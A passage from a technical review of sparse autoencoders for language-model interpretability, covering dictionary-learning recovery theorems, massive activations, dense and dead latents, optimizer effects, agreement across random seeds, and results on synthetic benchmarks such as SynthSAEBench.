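The average inner product of two independent samples is the squared length of the mean activation, so one can measure the bias without knowing the atoms. The theorem without the zero-mean condition has an error that more data can't remove, and the largest possible bias is of the same order as the square of that error.

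Arora and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces the average with the direction of greatest variance, and they state that it works when the means are not zero. But in their bound they drop the products of different coefficients because the signs are independent, and those products average to zero only if the coefficients' means are zero. They report, without giving figures, that K-SVD, a popular alternating method, did worse in their experiments when the means were not zero.

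### What subtracting the mean repairs

One remedy is to subtract the mean activation from every sample. If a feature has a coefficient of 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest, this changes the coefficients to 1 − p and −p. If the features are independent, the spread returns to about kμ/√n.

The theorem still doesn't strictly apply, because it requires the coefficient to average zero when the feature is active, and that average is now 1 − p. Taking two random activations and subtracting the second from the first comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Atoms from the first have a coefficient of +1 and atoms from the second have −1, so the signs are random, but k doubles.

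Both remedies depend on the features being independent. In the subtracted pairs, features that always occur together have the same sign, which violates the fourth condition. Subtracting the mean leaves some of the common part when the number of active features varies. If all atoms have an inner product of μ/√n with each other, this remainder has a standard deviation of μ/√n times the variance of the number of active features. For independent features, that variance is about k, so with n = 4,096, μ = 1 and k = 20, the standard deviation of the remainder is 0.31. But if the number of active features has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because code activates more features than dialogue, it is 1.56.

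A more serious problem is that a few extreme values can determine the mean.

### Massive activations

Massive activations are enormous values in a few coordinates of the activation on a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. After subtracting the mean, Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance massive activations put along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of their ten models, the share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

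Suppose that 1% of tokens have a large coefficient along PC1, the other, ordinary tokens have none, and the rest of each activation has a typical length of 1. For PC1 to hold 99.9% of the variance, the large coefficient must be about 320, so the mean activation has a coefficient of 3.2 along PC1. Subtracting the mean to remove bias instead gives every ordinary token a coefficient of −3.2, which biases the inner product of any two ordinary tokens upward by about 10.

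The assumed 1% is close to what Delisle and Tan found when they tested the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs. They removed activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median, and each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested. Hardly any activations therefore lie between 5 and 20 times the median, so the massive ones form a separate group rather than a gradual tail. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations occur mainly on the first token, and leaving that token out lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

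Such outliers have little effect on a median. Dorrell proves that as the L1 penalty approaches zero, the best decoder bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In the example, this median would stay near the 99% of tokens that are ordinary.

### How they affect SAEs

A single latent along PC1 could reconstruct the massive part. Two latents at 60 degrees to PC1, on opposite sides of it, could also do so, because their perpendicular parts cancel. To produce a value of 1 along PC1, each of the two needs a coefficient of 1, so the L1 penalty is twice as large as with a single latent. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so its loss is the same for both solutions as long as one of its k active latents isn't needed for anything else.

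In Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs, between 38 and 106 latents per model together represent PC1, and the latents involved differ between random seeds. These latents look important because switching one off damages the model's predictions. The damage occurs because the other latents' components perpendicular to PC1 no longer cancel out.

The table shows the share of latents that have a counterpart in another run. Two latents are counterparts if the cosine between their decoder directions is at least 0.7. A latent's importance is the increase in the language model's loss when that latent is set to zero.

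| Model | Variance along PC1 | All latents, TopK | Top 50 by importance, TopK | Top 50, TopK without PC1 | Top 50, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 46% | 6% | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 47% | 5.5% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66% | 56% | 86% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 63% | 10% | 85.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58% | 80.5% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58% | 90% | 87% | 95% |

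For the fifth column, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component before training and added it back to the SAE's output. This also reduced the reconstruction error in the other directions, by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested. Part of the reason is that a standard SAE has less capacity left for those directions. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B pointed partly along PC1.

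There is strong evidence that the missing penalty causes the instability. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, agreement among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. However, removing PC1 left agreement across whole dictionaries between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement between runs has some other cause.

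The split also makes the sizes of co-active latents depend on each other. Delisle and Tan took the latents most aligned with PC1 and divided the sum of the squared lengths of their separate contributions outside PC1 by the squared length of their combined contribution. Without cancellation the ratio should be near 1, and random sets of latents gave 0.89 to 0.99. The aligned latents gave 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Cancellation this exact is possible only if the coefficients rise and fall together. But the SAE creates this dependence, so it is not evidence about the model's own features. The related strengths of the "some of" and "all of" latents in Gemma-2-2B are a better sign that the fourth condition fails in the model itself.

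### Small coefficients

A trained SAE provides little evidence about whether the model's coefficients stay away from zero, because each type of SAE handles small values differently. JumpReLU's thresholds always leave a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero activation. With an L1 penalty, a latent's activations can get arbitrarily close to zero, but only because of shrinkage, which also sets the smallest ones to zero. TopK's cutoff changes from token to token.

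In TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most active latents were always the same. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the text, while the other is active on about 35% and is stronger earlier. TopK appeared to be cutting off the weaker activations of both. A feature that tracks a gradual quantity such as position must take small values somewhere, so it can't satisfy the second condition.

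By contrast, the third most active latent, which marks the first token, had a nearly constant activation. Its most common value always fell between 14.6 and 14.8. The theorem of Arora and colleagues allows nearly constant coefficients, but the uniqueness results of Nelson and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues require coefficients that vary.

### Dense latents

Latents active on more than 10% of tokens are called dense. They could be a training artifact, or the activations could contain something that is nearly always present. Sun and colleagues tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B by removing the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing an equally large set of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

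Sun and colleagues measured how often dense latents form opposite pairs. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine between the encoder directions by the cosine between the decoder directions, then scored each latent by its highest product with any other latent. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would score just as high, but they checked for duplicates and found none. They found the same pattern in GPT-2, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

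Some pairs have an identifiable role:

- One pair reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine above 0.75.
- Several latents follow the position in a sentence, paragraph or document.
- One pair at layer 25 follows the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Removing the pair's direction lowers the entropy, so the model seems to use it.

Position and uncertainty have some value on every token, so they don't fit a model in which features are usually absent. Dense latents also take up much of the sparsity limit. At layer 25, 21 dense latents promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter. These are 20% of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 105, and together they add at least ten active latents to the average token. The sparsity limit, √n/log n, is only 6.2 for this model with all constants set to 1.

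The retraining experiment is good evidence that the dense subspace is real, but weaker evidence that each dense latent is a feature. Sun and colleagues point out that dense latents are active together so often that other directions in the same subspace would reconstruct it equally well. They suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, and they explain fewer than half of the latents.

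Gao and colleagues had interpreted the pairs differently. They could not make sense of the less active latent in each pair, and guessed that, because optimization had failed, it cancels mistaken activations of the other.

### Why a dense variable splits in two

Dorrell shows that opposite pairs can arise even when optimization succeeds. He considers activations that vary along a single direction and an SAE with an L1 penalty close to zero. The SAE then reconstructs every value x almost perfectly. Its only remaining loss is the average distance between x and the decoder bias, which is smallest when the bias is the median of x.

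Suppose a feature has a strength of 0 on 60% of tokens, 1 on 20%, 2 on 10%, and 3 on 10%. If the bias is set to the median, which is 0, all other values lie above it, so one latent is enough. The average coefficient size is then 0.7. A bias of 1 would raise it to 0.9.

Now suppose the strength is 0 on only 40% of tokens, and 1, 2 and 3 on 20% each. Moving the bias from 0 to the new median of 1 lowers the average coefficient from 1.2 to 1.0. The SAE then needs one latent for strengths above 1 and an opposite latent for strengths below 1, each active on 40% of tokens.

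A variable generally gets one latent if it is active on less than half of the tokens and two opposite latents if it is active on more. Neither of the two is then active on more than half of the tokens, which matches the range Sun and colleagues found. A small cluster of extreme values does not get its own latent, a possibility Dorrell had considered. Under an L1 penalty, one direction never needs more than two latents, whereas TopK SAEs use dozens for PC1.

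In the second example, the SAE uses a pair of opposite latents to represent a feature that is never negative, so such a pair is not evidence that the model uses negative coefficients. The downward latent is active exactly when the feature is absent, which could explain why Gao and colleagues found one member of each pair hard to interpret.

The explanation relies on a threshold of one half that comes from the L1 penalty, but Sun and colleagues found their pairs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents without penalizing their size. For those SAEs, the simpler explanation is that a signed variable needs two latents because latents can't be negative. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear when an SAE can use negative coefficients, which fits either explanation.

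## Training from random initialization with Adam

Even if activations met every condition on atoms, supports and coefficients, the theorems would not cover SAEs, because people don't train SAEs with the algorithms in the proofs. The 2015 theorem by Arora and colleagues comes closest to covering them.

| | 2015 theorem | Typical SAE training |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Every atom within about 1/log n of a true one | Random directions |
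| Encoder | Inner products with the current atoms, cut off at a fixed threshold | Separately learned weights, followed by ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU |
| Update | Plain steps, each averaged over about mk fresh samples | Adam, on batches of a few thousand tokens |
| Unused atoms | None, because each one starts near a feature | Resampling or an extra loss |

Adam is an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The batches are small compared with the mk samples in the theorem. With m = 65,536 and k = 50, an average atom is active about three times in a batch of 4,096 tokens, compared with 2,500 times in mk samples.

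The update rule is a smaller difference between the theorem and SAE training. The theorem's rule multiplies the reconstruction error by the signs of the coefficients, while the gradient for an SAE's decoder multiplies it by the coefficients themselves. Arora and colleagues also prove convergence for a variant of the second rule, but the proof requires a limit on how often three atoms are active together and an extra projection after each step. They think the projection may be unnecessary.

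### How far away a random start is

For n = 4,096 and a constant of 1, the theorem requires each starting atom to have a cosine of at least about 0.993 with a true one. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with a given atom. The closest of 65,536 random directions has a cosine of about 0.074, which is an angle of 86 degrees. An SAE would need more than 10^3,700 random latents before one was likely to start close enough.

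Extra width barely helps. Doubling the best cosine from 0.074 would take about 2 × 10^19 latents.

The 2015 algorithm would barely change a randomly initialized dictionary. If 50 atoms are active with coefficients of ±1, the inner product of an activation with a random direction has a standard deviation of √50/64, or 0.11. The algorithm sets anything below 0.5 to zero, so a token would activate an average of about 0.4 latents out of 65,536. A TopK SAE doesn't have this problem, because it keeps a fixed number of latents however small their outputs are.

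Some practitioners use samples as starting atoms instead of random directions. A sample that is the sum of 50 nearly perpendicular atoms has a cosine of about 0.14 with each of them. That is twice the cosine of the best random direction, but the angle is still 82 degrees. Arora and colleagues write that this method often works, as does a random start, but that they can't analyze it.

The limit on k also depends on where the atoms start. Once the algorithm gets the supports and signs right, its updates improve the atoms even when k is within logarithmic factors of n. If the supports are uniformly random and the atoms start close enough, the thresholding step also works for k up to order n/log n. However, this result requires every cosine between true atoms to be below 1/log² n. For n = 4,096 that is 0.014, less than the typical cosine between two random directions.

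### Encoding in one step

The 2015 proof shows that a single pass of inner products and a threshold recovers the correct support with very high probability if the estimated dictionary is close to the true one, the atoms are incoherent, and k is small.

When atoms overlap and the data are noisy, a single pass loses information. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* gives an example in which rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn, and rain also wets the roof. With the lawn's wetness held fixed, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 29% if the roof is halfway between dry and wet, and 3% if it is fully wet. The best encoder that uses only one weighted sum of the two measurements estimates these probabilities as 14% and 6%.

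The paper proves that this is a general limitation, assuming independent features with coefficients of 0 or 1 and Gaussian noise. If an atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single inner product gives the exact probability that its feature is active. The result covers ReLU SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, where each latent's activity depends on the outputs of the others.

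An encoder can give inexact probabilities and still select the right latents most of the time, so the proposition doesn't show that these SAEs fail. A better encoder may not be enough to recover the features either. The paper cites an experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) in which replacing an SAE's encoder with iterative inference did not close the gap in feature recovery as long as the learned atoms stayed the same.

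### How latents die

A ReLU latent outputs zero whenever its pre-activation is negative. Its decoder gradient is the error multiplied by its output, so that gradient is also zero, as is the gradient for its encoder weights. If the pre-activation is negative on every token, the latent receives no gradient and stays dead unless a change elsewhere, such as in the decoder bias, revives it. An L1 penalty can cause this because it lowers the latent's bias a little each time the latent activates, and a badly aligned latent reduces the error too little to offset that. In a TopK SAE, a latent dies if its pre-activation is never among the k largest.

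Several methods aim to revive dead latents. Resampling gives them new directions, an auxiliary loss trains them to reconstruct what the other latents leave out, and "ghost gradients" give them an artificial gradient.

Resampling helps partly by giving latents a better initialization. If an SAE already reconstructs 45 of the 50 active atoms, the remaining error is the sum of the other five and has a cosine of about 0.45 with each. A latent that starts in this direction is much closer to a true atom than a randomly initialized one.

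*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* measured the effect of such repairs on synthetic data with 16,384 true atoms in 768 dimensions. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, and a latent counted as dead if it never activated on a million test samples. The recovery score is the average cosine similarity between each true atom and its matched learned atom.

| SAE | Dead latents, original recipe | Dead latents, modified recipe | Recovery, original | Recovery, modified |
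|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 9.6% | 3.1% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | 49% | 2.2% | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka | 30% | 3.0% | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The original recipes for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs already included an auxiliary loss. The modified recipes added resampling or, for BatchTopK, a rule that keeps each latent's strongest activation in every batch. They also changed the target L0 and lowered the learning rate toward the end of training.

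Dead latents can't explain most of the improvement for BatchTopK. Reviving 6.5% of the latents could raise the average cosine by at most about 0.065, even if every revived latent went from 0 to 1, but the average rose by 0.28. The latents that were already alive must have improved too. In the same experiment, an ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had only about 1% dead latents but scored just 0.65.

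The dead-latent rates that Gao and colleagues reported for language models were also far lower with repairs, though the SAEs differed in size.

### Feature starvation

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) argues that dead latents result from the geometry of the dictionary. For given atoms, an L1 penalty defines a best code for each activation, which the encoder has to learn to compute. When atoms overlap strongly, a small change in the activation can change the best code a lot. A single linear step followed by a ReLU can't reproduce these large changes, so some latents never activate.

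The sensitivity grows with the overlap between active and inactive atoms, and with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the active atoms' matrix of inner products. For two active atoms with a cosine of 0.9, that eigenvalue is 0.1, so its inverse is ten times as large as for perpendicular atoms.

To test this, they generated data from 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time, and used no repairs. When the atoms were independent random directions, few latents died. When every pair had a cosine of about 0.9, more than 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died at typical sparsity levels. In their own SAE, which adds a squared penalty and gives each latent its own L1 penalty, about 41% of the latents died.

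The experiment shows that strong overlap can kill latents, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The theory is about the L1 penalty, which TopK SAEs don't have. A simpler explanation may be that all the atoms share one large component, so the latents most closely aligned with it outrank the others on almost every input. A cosine of 0.9 between all pairs is also far from anything measured in trained SAEs.

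*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports other synthetic results that only partly fit the theory. The experiments trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 atoms in fewer and fewer dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents in 1,536 dimensions and over 1,200 in 256 dimensions, as the theory would suggest. But BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents in 1,536 dimensions than in 256, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the type the theory describes, had no dead latents in any number of dimensions tested.

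Chaudhry and colleagues report that their SAE also reduces the number of dead latents on Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B. However, it could penalize latents for rare features too heavily, because it raises the penalty on latents with a low average activation, and a latent for a rare feature has a low average even if it works perfectly. They delay this reweighting early in training because it would otherwise eliminate latents that are slow to become active.

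### Why rare features learn slowly

Suppose a feature is active with probability ρ and a coefficient of 1, its true atom is a, and its latent has the atom d and is active at the right times. If no other feature interferes, the squared error (halved for convenience) is ½‖a − d‖² when the feature is active. The gradient for d is then d − a, and it is zero when the feature is inactive. The average gradient is therefore

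ρ(d − a).

With plain gradient descent, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to ρ. A feature that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as many steps to learn equally well.

A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution, not by how much it changes the parameters. For the decoder, this means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often latents are active, alone and in pairs. For an isolated feature, the matrix's only entry is ρ, so its inverse cancels the factor of ρ in the gradient. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that, in general, all errors then shrink at the same rate. The theorem assumes that the codes stay fixed during the step and that the matrix exactly matches the activity in the current batch.

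Adam provides some of the same correction because it divides each gradient by the root mean square of recent gradients. If a feature is active on a fraction ρ of tokens, its average gradient is proportional to ρ, but the root mean square of the noise in that gradient is proportional to √ρ. Near the solution, where noise dominates, the rescaled gradient is therefore proportional to ρ/√ρ = √ρ. A feature that is 1,000 times rarer is then learned about 32 times more slowly, rather than 1,000 times.

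The paper proves a version of this, assuming that the codes are known and that Adam's scaling is fixed at its value at the solution. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent α over K features, the slowest direction takes at least K^α times as long to converge as the fastest under plain gradient descent, and at least K^(α/2) times as long with Adam. The table applies these formulas to the exponents measured in trained SAEs, assuming that each power law covers all of the SAE's latents.

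| SAEs | Exponent | Plain gradient | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents | 0.57 | 375 | 19 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.74 | 1,300 | 36 |
| Peter and Søgaard, 65,000 latents | 1.00 | 66,000 | 256 |
| Peter and Søgaard, 16,000 latents | 1.20 | 114,000 | 340 |

Early in training, Adam may do better than this. If a feature appears many times in every batch and its atom is still far off, the gradient is mostly signal. Its root mean square is then also proportional to ρ, so dividing by it cancels the ρ completely. Features that appear in few batches don't get this benefit. Rescaling the gradient also doesn't add examples, so even a natural gradient has to estimate a rare atom from a few noisy samples.

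The paper's experiments suggest that the encoder matters at least as much as the optimizer. The original BatchTopK SAE scored 0.30 out of 1 for how accurately it detected the rarest quarter of the 16,384 synthetic features, while the paper's own method, which combines natural gradients with iterative inference, scored 0.95. But two methods trained with Adam, another iterative method and the modified JumpReLU SAE, each scored 0.73.

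The natural-gradient method's advantage was smaller on Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, the best single latent predicted labels with 78.9% accuracy on average, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same number of tokens. The natural-gradient method took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### A training algorithm with a recovery theorem

Chen and colleagues prove what they believe is the first recovery guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. In their data model, each activation is a sparse sum of atoms with nonnegative coefficients. The atoms may outnumber the dimensions, but their number can grow only polynomially with n. The algorithm recovers every atom if the data come from this model and meet the theorem's further conditions.

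The SAE uses the same vector to encode and decode each latent. Gradient descent trains these vectors, but not the latents' biases. A separate rule sets the biases to control how often each latent is active:

1. Give each latent a target frequency p.
2. Over a large set of tokens, record how often the latent is active and its highest input.
3. If it is active more often than p, lower its bias by a small fraction of that highest input.
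4. If it is almost never active, raise its bias.

The loss is the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Latents between the two limits keep their biases, so p is more an upper limit than a target.

A rough calculation shows how such a rule can make use of a random start. It again assumes 50 active atoms and uses the latent with a cosine of 0.074 to some atom. When that atom's coefficient is 1, it adds 0.074 to the latent's input, while the other atoms add noise with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the bias lets the latent activate on 10% of tokens, the latent activates about 2.7 times as often when the atom is present. At 0.1% of tokens, the factor is about 7. The atom is therefore overrepresented in the tokens that train the latent, which pulls the latent toward it. This overrepresentation increases as the cosine grows.

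Chen and colleagues' proof also relies on a wide SAE having good starting latents by chance, so it doesn't need the 2015 theorem's separate initialization procedure.

Standard training controls activity less directly. With an L1 penalty, a latent's frequency depends on the balance between the penalty and the reconstruction error, and this balance shifts during training. TopK fixes the number of active latents per token but not how often each latent is active, so some can come to activate on many tokens while others stop activating.

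For language models, Chen and colleagues extend the theorem's algorithm by dividing the latents into equal groups. The first group has a target frequency of about 10%, and each later group has half the target of the previous one. This gives rare features their own latents, but it also makes the latents' frequencies reflect the trainer's choices. The method updates the biases every 50 steps and keeps them between −1 and 0, which allows a few latents to exceed the highest target. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and learned more consistent latents across random seeds. These results are encouraging for the method, but they don't show that the model's activations satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

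### Agreement between random seeds

If training recovered the true atoms, SAEs with different random starts would learn the same dictionary. Published estimates of their agreement range widely. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work with overlap as low as 30%, but reports an agreement of about 0.80 for its own TopK SAEs on language models.

These two figures measure different things. Song and colleagues pair the latents of two SAEs one to one and average their absolute cosines. An overlap is the share of latents whose cosine with their counterpart is above a cutoff. If 30% of latents matched exactly and the rest had a cosine of 0.7, the average would be 0.79, but the overlap at any cutoff above 0.7 would be 30%.

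An average of 0.80 could also arise if about three quarters of the latents matched exactly and the rest were dead. Dead latents mostly keep their random starting directions, so they agree between runs only by chance.

The average cosine that two unrelated dictionaries reach by chance depends strongly on the dimension. On ideal synthetic data with only 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Two unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAEs may have learned almost nothing. In 768 dimensions, unrelated dictionaries with 4,096 atoms would score only about 0.15, so a score of 0.80 on a language model is far above chance.

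The result of 0.97 may not hold for larger dictionaries. TopK SAEs agreed much less in Nelson and colleagues' noiseless 768-dimensional test, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues got a figure close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported.

Song and colleagues explain TopK's consistency with a uniqueness theorem. If a dictionary has m atoms and each sparse code uses k of them, there are C(m, k) possible supports. The theorem states that for some set of k · C(m, k)² codes, any two suitable dictionaries that reproduce the resulting data exactly must be the same up to order and scale. For 16 atoms with three active, that is 940,800 samples. They used 50,000, so recovery evidently doesn't require the full number. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, the number would be about 10^195. The theorem also applies only to SAEs that reach zero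 error, and it doesn't show that gradient descent from a random start will find one.

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues favor TopK, while Chen and colleagues rate L1 training as consistent and TopK as inconsistent, citing Paulo and Belrose (2025) for TopK's sensitivity to the random seed. Delisle and Tan found that the 50 latents that matter most to the model's predictions were more repeatable with an L1 penalty, which supports Chen and colleagues for those latents. This difference would barely affect the average used by Song and colleagues, because 50 latents among thousands have very little weight in it.

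Differences in SAE width probably also contribute to the range of estimates. Song and colleagues found that agreement depends on how often a latent is active, and rare latents get fewer examples to move them from their random initialization. Since wider SAEs add mostly rare latents, their average agreement could be lower even if their common latents matched as well as those in narrower SAEs.

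## Recovery on synthetic data that breaks the assumptions

On synthetic data, an experimenter can choose the true dictionary, violate the other conditions, and count how many of its atoms an SAE finds. The toy-model studies of wrong L0, hedging and absorption did this with at most 50 atoms. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 atoms and violates most of the conditions at once.

### How the benchmark generates an activation

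1. The atoms are random directions in 768 dimensions, which a short optimization pushes slightly apart. An average atom has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbor.
2. Their frequencies follow a power law with exponent 0.5, rescaled to run from 40% of samples down to 0.05%.
3. For each sample, the generator draws a normally distributed number for every atom. An atom is active if its number exceeds a threshold that matches its frequency. All the numbers depend partly on the same 25 random factors, which makes the supports correlated.
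4. The generator arranges 10,880 of the atoms in 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and the trees go down three levels below the root. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of the four siblings can be active at a time.
5. Active coefficients are positive. Their means fall from 5 for the most common atom to 4 for the rarest, with standard deviations typically around 0.5. A child's coefficient also rises and falls with its parent's.
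6. The activation is the sum of the active atoms times their coefficients, plus a small constant vector.

On average, 34 atoms are active. The table compares the data with the conditions of the classical theorems.

| Condition | In the benchmark | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse sums from a finite dictionary | True by construction, with no noise | Yes |
| Incoherent atoms | Nearly random directions | About as well as 768 dimensions allow |
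| k up to about √n/log n, here 4.2 | 34 on average | No |
| Similar frequencies | They differ by a factor of up to 800 | No |
| Bounded co-occurrence ratio | 100 for a child whose parent is active on 1% of samples | No |
| Coefficients with mean zero | All positive | No |
| Coefficients bounded away from zero | Mostly between 3 and 6 | Mostly |
| Coefficients independent given the support | Children's depend on their parents' | No |
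| Independent samples | Drawn separately | Yes |

The trees violate the co-occurrence condition far more than the random factors do. With the published settings, the numbers for two atoms typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. For two atoms of average frequency, this gives a co-occurrence ratio of roughly 0.6 to 1.6.

Even the rarest atom is active in about 100,000 of the 200 million training samples, whereas many concepts in text are thousands of times rarer.

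### Results by type of SAE

*SynthSAEBench* trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, a quarter of the number of atoms, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. It varied L0 from 15 to 45 and used two measures of recovery. The first pairs each latent with a different true atom and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The second, F1, measures how well a latent detects its atom by combining precision (how often the atom is active when the latent is) with recall (how often the latent is active when the atom is).

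Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly. Classifiers trained on the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common atoms, so the activations contained enough information to detect these atoms much better than any of the SAEs did.

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as it does in language models. An L0 of 25 seemed to work best for most of the SAEs, although 34 atoms are active on average. This agrees with the toy model in which the best L0 for an SAE with too few latents was below the true number of active features.

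*SynthSAEBench* attributes the imperfect recovery to the SAEs and their training, since the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in these data. This is convincing for F1, but less so for the cosines. The generator assigns the most common atoms to the trees first, so all but 128 of the 4,096 most common atoms are children. The data do not fully determine a child atom's direction, so an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still get a low cosine score.

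### Changing one condition at a time

*SynthSAEBench* varied superposition by changing the number of dimensions while keeping the 16,384 atoms. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* repeated the experiment without scaling children's coefficients by their parents'. The table shows its average cosines over three runs.

| SAE | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
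| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Adding dimensions did not help much. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did worse in 1,536 dimensions than in 768, and they had more dead latents. Superposition therefore can't be the main obstacle at the benchmark's standard size, though it clearly hurt three of the five SAE types in 256 dimensions.

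Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, gave the best reconstructions in the original experiments. As the number of dimensions fell, its explained variance rose but its recovery got worse. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as overfitting, in which the SAE uses accidental overlaps between atoms to reduce its error.

This is geometrically plausible, because the best of 4,096 random atoms captures about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 2% in 768. At an L0 of 25, matching pursuit makes 25 such choices, so in a small space it can reconstruct much of a vector even if its atoms are random. However, its cosines in the table decline only slightly, and in 256 dimensions they were the highest of the five. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that matching pursuit has found the true atoms, but that doesn't mean it finds them less well than other SAEs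 do.

Removing the random correlations made little difference. As correlation increased, explained variance generally rose and F1 fell slightly. But this experiment covers only a narrow range of correlations, because the generator shrinks the shared factors when they get too large. Typical correlations stop increasing at about 0.08, which means a co-occurrence ratio of about 2 for average atoms. Topics in text could easily produce ratios of 20 or 100.

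Making the coefficients more variable improved the cosines but lowered F1 for every type of SAE. At the highest setting, a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the active coefficients would be negative, and the generator sets those to zero. No SAE could detect these atoms, but the paper's definition still counts them as active, so part of the fall in F1 comes from the scoring.

None of the experiments removes the trees, so the results don't show how much of the shortfall is due to parent-child pairs, the most extreme violation in the data. One experiment makes the trees deeper, with two children per parent and six levels, and the ranking of the SAEs stays about the same.

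### Independent features in a smaller space

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data without the correlations or the trees. They generated it from 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, which activated independently, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted an atom as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

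| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 atoms) | 7% to 9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance with equal frequencies, and all four types explained about 71% with unequal frequencies. A reader could not tell from these figures that most of the atoms were missing.

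Unequal frequencies alone made TopK miss more than half of the atoms. Almost all the atoms that the SAEs found were common. The frequencies ranged from 6% down to three in a million, so some of the rarest atoms may have had too few examples. Unequal frequencies slightly helped the other types of SAE, because the most common atoms became easier to find.

The near-total failure of three types of SAE on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data may be specific to how crowded those data are. The compressed-sensing requirement k log(m/k) is about 101, just above the 100 available dimensions. Relative to their own requirements, the benchmark with 16,384 atoms has 3.7 times as many dimensions, and the language models compared earlier have 2.3 to 14 times as many if L0 is used for k. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder, because real features are correlated,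 but by this measure the language models are less crowded than the synthetic data.

The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample, but doesn't test this explanation. TopK SAEs did much worse in the noiseless 768-dimensional experiment described earlier, where separately trained dictionaries agreed poorly. TopK's success in this experiment is therefore not a good reason to prefer it for language models.

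### One latent for every atom

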